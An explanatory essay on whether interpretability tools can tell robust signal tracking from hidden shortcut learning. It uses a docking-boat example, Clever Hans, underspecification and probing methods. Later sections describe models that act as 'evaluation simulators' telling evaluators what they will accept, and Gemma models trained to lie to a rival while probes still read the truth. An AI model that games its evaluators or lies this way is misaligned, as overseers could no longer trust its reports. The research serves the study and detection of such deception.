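# Can interpretability tools tell robust tracking of a signal from a learned shortcut that has not yet failed?

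## What is the difference between tracking a signal and following a shortcut that still works?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a learned rule that produces right answers by relying on something that merely tends to accompany the thing of interest. For example, a program may identify photographs of cows by detecting grass. As long as every cow stands in a meadow, the program is right, and its score doesn't show how it reached its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under one name, including image classifiers that missed cows on a beach and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but badly on those from new ones. The detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to guess based on how common pneumonia was there.

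Those shortcuts were discovered because they failed. A shortcut that has not yet failed is harder to detect. A system may respond to the thing its designers care about, or to a stand-in that has so far always matched it, and its behavior looks the same either way. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems, might help researchers determine which one the system is using before the two stop matching. Researchers disagree about whether current tools can do this.

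### Trained networks

The systems at issue are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as the pixels of a camera image, into an output, such as a steering command. The numbers a network computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the network on many examples, scoring its outputs, and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve the score. The training distribution is the kinds of situation those examples cover and how often each occurs. An agent here is a network whose outputs are actions.

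Designers specify how a network learns but not what rule it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks.

### The docking agent

Imagine an agent that steers a small boat to a dock at night. A beacon on the dock flickers four times a second, and the agent should steer towards it. The agent's camera also picks up other lights, all steady. In every training scene, the beacon happens to be the brightest light in view.

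The *signal* is the state of the world outside the agent that it should respond to, here the position of the beacon. The *signature* is the pattern the signal leaves in the agent's observations, here a patch of light that flickers four times a second, which the agent can use to recognise the signal. A *proxy* is another feature, here brightness, that agrees with the signal on the data seen so far but can disagree with it on other data. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that depends on a proxy instead of the signature.

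Training could produce at least three different agents. One steers to the flickering patch, another to the brightest patch, and a third to a weighted average of the two positions, with, say, 70% of the weight on the flicker. In the training scenes the flickering patch is also the brightest, so all three agents take the boat to the same place and earn the same score. If a trawler with a floodlight then moors nearby, the first agent docks, the second heads for the trawler, and the third heads for the water in between. A scene like this, in which the signal and a proxy call for different responses, is called a *conflict case*.

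Training may favour brightness over the flicker. An agent can read brightness from a single camera frame but must compare several frames to detect a flicker. Training tends to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, and it also tends to pick the proxy when the relevant feature is noisier. Spray on the lens would make the flicker noisier than the brightness.

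In a toy example of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the other two. The network could have solved the task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it had learned. When the experimenters broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same calculation at every position in the image.

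Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as its training data, and this is true of much larger systems too. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several robot-control models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then gave the models the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. Some models reached for the object that the camera angle suggested. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, never did, and it completed the instructed task at least some of the time. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language with another company's model made the shortcut appear.

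### What robust tracking requires

All three docking agents do equally well on the training scenes, so the difference between them is what they would do in other scenes. An agent shows *robust tracking* when its response follows the signal across a stated range of changed conditions, including those in which proxies disagree with the signal. To meet this definition, a docking agent would have to change its steering to match if only the beacon moved, and keep its steering the same if only the brightest light moved.

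*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes the second requirement as the condition that arbitrary changes to the irrelevant feature do not change the prediction. For instance, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a review that praises some tasty food should not change whether a program classifies the review as favourable. This requirement is too easy to meet on its own. A docking agent with its camera unplugged meets it, because no light affects its steering.

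Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, put both requirements into one score for robots that act on camera images and instructions. They make two kinds of edit to the robot's input. A null edit leaves the correct action as it was, for example by adding a decoy object out of the gripper's path. A causal edit changes the correct action by a known amount, for example by naming a different object in the instruction. Let S be the average fraction of the required change that the robot's action makes after a causal edit. Let R be the average size of the change after a null edit, as a proportion of the size of the correct action. Both run from 0 to 1, with values outside that range counted as 0 or 1, and the score is

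2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R)).

It is high only if S is high and R is low. For the docking agent, suppose the correct action in the original scene is a 20-degree turn and each edit shifts one light by 20 degrees.

| Agent | Change in steering when only the flicker moves | Change in steering when only the brightest light moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the flicker | 20° | 0° | 1 |
| Follows the brightness | 0° | 20° | 0 |
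| Mixes them, 70% flicker | 14° | 6° | 0.7 |
| Ignores all lights | 0° | 0° | 0 |

(For the brightness-follower the formula gives zero divided by zero, which it makes sense to count as zero.)

Real systems fall between the extremes. Liu and colleagues report that a robot policy with ordinary training completed 42% of fifty pick-and-place cases and scored 0.28 on the visual edits. After training on data designed to make the shortcuts insufficient, it completed 84% and scored 0.62. This is a large improvement, but the policy still responds partly to the wrong things. Gerigk and colleagues compute a comparable score from activations. It is near 0 for a pure shortcut and rises towards 1 as the instruction has more influence and the camera angle has less.

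Robustness is a matter of degree in another way. No agent has direct access to the beacon, so even the flicker-follower relies on a cue. A trawler's lamp that flickered four times a second would mislead it just as a floodlight misleads the brightness-follower. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze while aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that nobody can measure objectively what goal an agent has. The point about cues doesn't depend on that conclusion. Searching for yellow is a good way to find cheese where cheese is the only yellow thing. The flicker is a signature and the brightness a proxy because the flicker goes with the beacon in all the conditions that matter to the user, while the brightness does so only in some of them.

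Which features count as proxies also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. The lake behind a bird is a distraction if the task is to classify the bird, but if the task is to classify the habitat, the lake is the evidence and the bird is the distraction.

A claim of robust tracking has to include the range over which it holds. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes robustness as typically a relative concept, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, treating a robustness claim as incomplete if it omits either the distribution of tasks or the set of changes. The 2026 paper's supporting theorem, as stated, holds only for a standard that tolerates no failures, but the need for a stated range does not depend on the theorem. For the docking agent, a complete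 claim might be that it tracks the signal on clear nights with up to ten other lights of any brightness, none of them flickering between three and five times a second.

### Clever Hans

A horse named Hans is the classic case of a shortcut that kept working. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent years instructing him and rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots. By 1904 Hans was tapping his hoof to answer sums, add fractions and give calendar dates. Thousands of people watched him over many months, including expert trainers of trick animals, and none found a regular signal. That September, a commission reported that it had found no tricks either.

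People were particularly impressed that Hans also answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away. This was a real change of conditions, but the strangers knew the answers too, and Hans's success turned out to depend on that.

In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he alternated between tests in which the questioner knew the answer and tests in which nobody present did. When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. To test sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear and asked for the total. Hans gave 3 right answers in 31 tests when neither man knew the total, and 29 when they repeated the same tests knowing it. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight, since he was right 89% of the time when he could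 see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

Pfungst eventually noticed that after asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which cued Hans to start tapping. When the count reached the right number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly, which cued him to stop. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. In this case, the signal was the correct answer, the question carried its signature, and the questioner's posture was the proxy.

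A failure exposes a shortcut only if observers are willing to count it as a failure. Conflict cases had occurred earlier with Hans, who did badly whenever a questioner did not know the answer. His admirers explained that the sensitive animal noticed the person's ignorance and lost respect for them.

### Shortcuts that have not failed yet

Researchers still call this the Clever Hans effect. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites earlier findings that some models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays performed just as well after experimenters covered the lungs.

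When a shortcut fails, investigators can compare the input that produced the wrong response with similar inputs that went right, guess at the proxy, and construct further cases to test the guess. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun ran to the end of the level even after its designers had moved the coin elsewhere. A shortcut that has not failed provides no such error to study, and neither does robust tracking. Barez and colleagues make the same point about pairs of models that behave identically, one using robust features and the other a brittle shortcut. They note that without looking inside, nobody can tell which is which until something goes wrong in use.

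Interpretability tools do not automatically expose a shortcut. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers an image classifier that somebody else has trained. The horse pictures in its training data had a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, and the classifier learned to rely on the tag. The new user has no pictures with tags, so the classifier is accurate on everything the user tries, and tools that highlight the parts of an image behind each decision show nothing wrong. But if someone shows it a cat with a copyright tag, it reports a horse. The docking agent's shortcut stays hidden for the opposite reason, because its proxy is present in every scene and always agrees with the beacon.

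Researchers can gather three kinds of evidence about an agent that has not yet failed. First, they can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a chosen property, such as the position of the flickering light, from the agent's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Second, they can test the agent under a *distribution shift*, a change from the conditions it trained on, and record whether its behaviour still follows the signal. Third, they can change a suspected proxy inside the network and measure how the output changes. They do this either by removing or neutralising a component (*ablation*) or by replacing an internal state with the corresponding state from another run (*patching*).

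## Why can good behaviour not settle the question?

We can reduce the docking problem to two inputs. Let s be +1 if the beacon is to the right of the boat and −1 if it is to the left, and let p be defined the same way for the brightest light. The agent computes a·s + b·p, where a and b are its weights, and turns right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. The flicker-follower has weights a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, while the brightness-follower has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

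In training, s and p are always equal, so both agents get exactly +1 or −1 and turn towards the beacon every time. If the beacon is on the right and a trawler's floodlight is on the left, s is +1 and p is −1. The flicker-follower then gets 0.8 and turns right, while the brightness-follower gets −0.8 and turns left. The two agents take opposite actions whenever s and p differ.

More training scenes of the same kind would not help. As long as s equals p, the result is (a + b)·s, so performance depends only on the sum of the weights, while the larger weight determines the rule. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Here a small change in a has the same effect as a small change in b, so both weights change by the same amount. Weights usually start as random numbers, and whichever is larger at the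 start is still larger at the end.

The scale of the inputs can also determine which rule the network learns. Suppose the network receives brightness as 3p instead of p. Gradient descent then changes b three times as fast as a. If both weights start at zero, b ends up three times as large as a, and because it also multiplies an input three times as large, brightness has nine times the influence of the flicker. The network therefore relies mostly on the shortcut, even though both rules fit the training scenes equally well.

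Now suppose that s and p agree in only 99% of 10,000 scenes. The flicker-follower is right in all of them and the brightness-follower is wrong in 100. Only those 100 scenes can distinguish the two rules, though any one of them is enough. Someone who tests an agent on 100 fresh scenes has a 37% chance of meeting no conflict case (0.99 to the power of 100), and needs about 300 scenes to bring that chance below 5%. A score of 99% may not cause alarm, since a few errors could come from spray on the lens. A large network could also follow brightness and memorise the 100 exceptions, which would give it a perfect training record but leave it wrong on new conflict cases.

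If 10,000 randomly chosen scenes contain no conflict case, a tester can be 95% confident that conflicts make up less than about 0.03% of scenes of that kind. This assurance holds for nights like those in training, but not for a harbour full of trawlers. Statisticians call a question *identifiable* if the available evidence is, in principle, enough to answer it. Without conflict cases, the agent's rule is not identifiable from its behaviour.

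### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same problem in systems built for practical use (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D individually. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the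 second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D they gave the fitting procedure.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

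The spread among the copies does not reveal which proxies they used, but an experiment on the language model BERT comes closer to doing so. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, from different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions performed about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then had each version compare sentences about someone in a profession, such as a doctor, with the same sentences about a man or a woman. They checked how closely each version's ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so versions with nearly the same test results relied on a gender stereotype to very different degrees.

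Other shortcuts arise because training pushes every copy of a model towards them. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and the marks can carry information that is not in the picture of the lesion. A classifier that ignores the ink loses accuracy on the training distribution, so training favours using it. Retraining with new seeds and looking for disagreement can miss this kind of shortcut, because copies that all rely on the ink will agree with one another. Docking agents that all receive brightness as the stronger input will also agree.

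Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But their measure is an average over text, so the models could still disagree on rare conflict cases, and they agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Variation between seeds remains a problem in medical imaging, where *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates how much it raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

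### When the proxy is the evaluator's opinion

Some of the hardest cases involve agents that answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would look good on camera only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is how to train it to report what it represents. Here the signal is the truth, and the proxy is what the people checking the answers would conclude.

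Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles represent facts about the environment, squares represent the agent's decisions, and diamonds represent its utility, the quantity that training rewards. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides. A distribution shift changes the probabilities attached to some variables, for example by making floodlights common. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent in this framework supplies a policy for every possible shift. The agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal.

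A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two utilities if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. "Reach the beacon" and "reach the brightest light" are two such utilities for the docking agent. Lemma 1 applies where three things hold:

- Training may return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions.
- The environment is ambiguous between the intended utility and another one.
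- Under some new shift, every policy that is optimal for the other utility does very badly on the intended one.

Training may then produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal under the new shift, as the CoinRun agent did. The proof constructs such an agent, which acts optimally for the wrong utility everywhere. This makes it optimal for the intended utility on all the training distributions, so its performance there gives no reason to reject it.

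Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer checking its answers. The agent could be honest in their sense, giving the answer that is most probable under its internal model, or it could be an *evaluation simulator*, giving the answer the engineer would accept. The two answers are the same on easy code but differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

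In Theorem 5.1, the engineer makes learnable mistakes in training, such as always overlooking one type of bug. The engineer's mistaken answer then earns the reward, so every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Purely random mistakes do not have this effect, because an agent that cannot predict them still does best by giving the most probable answer. In Theorem 5.2, the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other code. Training may then produce either the honest agent or the simulator.

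The word "may" depends on an assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. One summary of the result in their abstract omits this condition, but the proof requires it. Given indifference, the conclusion follows almost immediately, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely training is to produce the simulator. Someone who expects gradient descent to strongly favour honest answers can therefore accept the theorem and remain optimistic.

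Real training favours some rules over others that are equally successful. In the two-weight example it favoured the stronger input, and in the experiment with stars and moons a convolutional network could not have learned the shortcut. Developers who understood these biases well enough could choose a design that favours the signal. For question-answering agents, nobody has shown whether training favours an honest agent or an evaluation simulator. The simulator might be harder to learn because it needs a model of the evaluator as well as of the world. But an honest agent has to turn its own internal states into answers, including on subjects where it has never received feedback.

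The theorems also rest on narrower assumptions. The developers can base rewards only on what they observe. The agent's internal model has the same variables as the real environment, and the agent makes no errors about its own inputs. Each question is about the value of one variable, and both sides understand it in the same way. The evaluator always gives its best guess, based on a correct model of the world. Most of these assumptions make honest answers easier to get, so dropping them is unlikely to make correct feedback sufficient.

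### Does robustness require an understanding of the environment?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of what affects what and how strongly. A docking agent with such a model would have the information that a floodlight does not mark a dock. But coping with many different nights does not establish that an agent has this model or will cope with new nights, because those nights may not cover a large enough set of shifts.

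The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit, and that turning on the switch lights the lamp 80% of the time. An experimenter announces that the lamp will be unplugged with probability q, and that otherwise the switch will be on. The best bet is "lit" as long as 0.8 × (1 − q) is more than a half, or q is below 37.5%. An observer who sees the agent change its bet at that point can work backwards to the 80%. Richens and Everitt show that enough experiments of this kind recover the whole causal structure relevant to the agent's utility, for almost all environments that meet their conditions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities have an error that grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

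Good behaviour still does not show that the agent tracks the signal, because the theorem assumes robustness. It requires the agent to do well under all local shifts, which are changes to a variable that do not depend on the other variables, and under all mixtures of such shifts. For the docking agent, these include scenes where the beacon is dim and something else is bright. Anyone who could establish that the agent does well under all these shifts would already know that it tracks the signal.

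In their theorem, Richens and Everitt also assume that the utility is known and that the agent does well by it. An agent that heads for the brightest light could have a perfect causal model of the harbour and use it to reach the trawler by the quickest route. Friedl and colleagues construct an agent of this kind for Lemma 1, with a correct model of everything except the utility. Finding an accurate world model inside an agent would therefore not show which thing in the model guides its actions.

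Richens and Everitt point out that when training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn it unless something else about the learning procedure does. If the beacon is the brightest light in every training scene, the scenes alone cannot guarantee a robust agent, however many there are.

The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its utility, such as classifying images. It does not cover tasks like steering a boat, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent can choose the best actions for immediate results without having learned how those actions change the environment, so competence at a narrow task does not imply a world model.

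### How much can behaviour predict?

Behaviour still provides some evidence about what an agent will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under two favourable assumptions: that the agent's internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, and that the agent always picks the decision its model rates best.

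Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient. A variable Z, representing blood pressure, is 1 for two of the types and 0 for the other three. Hospitals now want to use the AI for patients taking a drug that sets Z to 1 for everybody. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models, here called A and B, that match the training data exactly but differ on the new patients.

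| | Success rate in training | Success rate with Z set to 1, model A | Success rate with Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0, even though their behaviour in training does not distinguish them.

The disagreement is possible because three of the five types never had Z = 1 in training. The two types that did contribute 20 percentage points to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. The other three could add or subtract up to 60 points, so the advantage in the AI's internal model could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. An observer could predict the choice only if the whole range lay on one side of zero. With two treatments and no other information about the patient, this can happen only if Z was 1 in more than half of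 the training cases. As Z = 1 becomes rarer in training, the range widens towards −100 to +100 points. If a condition never occurred in training, as with a conflict case that has never come up, the data do not narrow the range at all.

Bellot and colleagues also show that training the agent in several environments, including ones where experimenters have set some of Z's counterpart variables, narrows the range of decisions it might make. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any of its possible decisions.

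All this assumes that the AI pursues the outcome the observer measures, but it may have learned to pursue a proxy for recovery instead. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the range is again −100 to +100 points. If the observer knows that the proxy registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, whichever treatment the AI chooses, the range narrows only to between −64 and +82 points, which still leaves both choices open. Knowing how the proxy relates to recovery would help, but the observer would have to learn that from something other than the record of good behaviour.

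### The same behaviour with different internals

These limits apply to observers who see only an agent's behaviour and to training that rewards only that behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide training feedback, but leave this to future work. In the two-weight example, someone who reads 0.9 and 0.1 from the agent's memory knows what it will do when a trawler arrives, without having to see a conflict case.

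Real networks have no weight labelled "flicker", and networks that behave similarly can work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines copies of a small language model, Pythia-14M, trained from different seeds. The copies improved in much the same way at working out the meaning of ambiguous words, but the attention heads most involved (components that pass information between words) were in different layers in different copies. Such a difference may leave behaviour the same on every input, so finding that two agents differ inside does not show that one of them follows a shortcut.

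Rajcic and Søgaard regard this variety as a serious obstacle to reading goals from internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifier may have missed information that was there, which seems likely, since a network's weights determine everything it computes. Still, raw weights are unpromising to study. Activations are easier to work with, because an investigator can move the beacon, or only the floodlight, and record which activations change. Whether claims about internals are themselves identifiable is a further problem.

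## What does it prove that a probe can read the signal inside the agent?

Suppose an investigator trains a probe on the docking agent's activations, and the probe gives the beacon's position correctly in almost every scene. The activations then contain information about the position, at least in scenes of that kind. That information might come from the brightness of a light rather than the flicker, and even if it comes from the flicker, the agent may steer by something else.

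### Training and scoring a probe

The investigator runs the trained agent on many scenes and records its activations at one layer, a stage of the network's calculation. Call this list of numbers h. Each scene gets a label saying whether the beacon was to the right or the left of the boat. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes a score

z = w·h + b,

which means multiplying each activation by its own weight, adding up the results and adding a constant b. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability that the beacon is on the right, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. The agent itself does not change. The investigator then tests the probe on scenes held back from its training.

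Accuracy depends on where the investigator draws the line between "left" and "right", so many studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three scenes with the beacon on the right, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two scenes with it on the left. It ranks five of the six right-left pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so reversing its scores would produce an excellent detector.

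Some investigators use small neural networks as probes, which can find properties that a linear probe misses. However, such a probe may compute a property that the agent does not. If the agent's activations preserve several whole camera frames, a powerful enough probe could compare the frames and detect the flicker even if the agent never does. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a network's activations preserve all the information in the input, an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

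### Decoding, representing and using

A probe's score directly measures only whether the signal is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the agent's activations on some stated set of scenes. A stronger claim is that the agent represents the signal, meaning that some part of the activations changes when only the beacon moves and the brightest light stays where it is. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) uses a similar test to define which features derive from a concept. Robust tracking also requires that the agent uses the signal, so that its steering changes because that part of the activations changes.

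An agent might store only the position of the brightest light, in a harbour where that light is the beacon in 98% of scenes. A probe for the beacon's position could then recover only the position of the brightest light, but it would still be 98% accurate. Its errors would be exactly the conflict cases, where another light is brighter than the beacon. The agent's activations would not change if the beacon's flicker moved to a dimmer lamp, but an investigator who looked only at the average accuracy would conclude that the agent represents the beacon's position.

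Another agent could store both positions but steer only by brightness. A probe that reads the flicker is right in all 1,000 scenes, including the 20 conflict cases, yet the agent still heads for the trawler in all 20. This time the investigator is right that the agent represents the beacon's position, and has checked this on conflict cases, but would be wrong to infer that the agent will dock.

A probe can also make a reliable agent look unreliable. Suppose an agent stores both positions and steers by the flicker, but the probe has learned to read brightness. The probe will then fail in conflict cases where the agent docks safely.

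| Agent stores | Agent steers by | Probe reads | Probe accuracy, all scenes | Probe accuracy, conflict cases | Agent in conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Brightness | Brightness | 98% | 0% | Heads for the trawler |
| Both | Brightness | Flicker | 100% | 100% | Heads for the trawler |
| Both | Flicker | Brightness | 98% | 0% | Docks |

The shortcut can therefore lie in the agent, in the probe or in both. The top and bottom rows have identical probe results, although one agent follows the proxy and the other follows the signal.

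In real networks, too, whether a probe can read information does not reliably show whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. Probes could read the count from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the same positions did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a part of the network is unimportant. How strongly decodable information affects the output can also vary between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the directions that encoded a word's category substantially influenced the output of two Llama models but often had only a weak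 influence in Qwen3 14B, even though the categories were still reasonably easy to decode there.

### When the probe takes the shortcut

A probe's training data can fit more than one rule, just as an agent's can. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that shows that this can badly mislead an investigator. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions. It should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu used rewards to train copies of Gemma-2-9B until they lied to the rival every time, then trained probes to read the true bit from the activations just before the answer.

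A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable from the activations when the model lied, though an investigator with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had learned to hide or discard it.

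With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always equal, so training a probe to read one is the same as training it to read the other. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on more ally conversations cannot reveal it. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer perfectly will get the truth backwards every time. In an experiment with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both were 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

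The comparison between the Gemma probes has some weaknesses. The better probe trained on about twice as many examples. The bit also appears in the model's instructions, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the input. The better probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Pushing the activations along that probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 of the model's lies truthful. The remedy is also hard to apply because it requires labelled conflict cases, and someone monitoring a model that has never visibly lied may not have any.

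A few conflict cases in the training data may not be enough either. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely on a proxy even when the signal alone would give it perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes that maximise their margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. Logistic regression, the standard method for training linear probes, approaches the same solution under mild conditions if it trains long enough on examples that a line can separate.

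Suppose the docking agent's activations in ordinary scenes record both the flicker and the brightness as +1 when the beacon is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. In the few conflict scenes, the beacon is close, so the flicker is +3 or −3, while the brightness is −1 or +1 respectively. A probe could classify all these scenes correctly by using only the flicker, or by giving the flicker and the brightness equal weights of 0.5. The equal weights make the margin about 1.4 times as wide, so training produces those. If the boat then meets a distant beacon on the right (flicker +1) and a strong floodlight on the left (brightness −2), the score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the probe wrongly places the beacon on the left.

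The proxy gets weight here because it agrees with the signal in the scenes nearest the dividing line, where the flicker is weakest. Investigators who collect conflict cases should therefore include difficult ones.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers studying language models developed safeguards against versions of these problems years ago, and these are still in use. Hewitt and Liang tested how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "cat", for example, had the same tag. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them.

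Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on labels that had nothing to do with ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but considerably more selective on the second.

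This safeguard would not expose a docking probe that reads brightness. Brightness predicts the beacon's position well and random labels badly, so the probe would have high selectivity. Investigators can design a control for a *confounder*, a property that varies with the one under study and that they might mistake for it, but only if they have thought of that confounder.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average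 of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, which shows that they detect more than position.

*Amnesic probing* is meant to test whether a model uses a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for the property and then replace the activations h with

h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w,

which deletes whatever lies along the probe's weights w. They train a new probe on what remains, delete again, and repeat until no linear probe can do better than always guessing the commonest label. If the model then performs worse at its main task, this suggests that it was using the property.

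Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's final-layer activations while it predicted words. A probe could read a word's broad part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing this information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Another probe could detect with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties they studied, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected word prediction.

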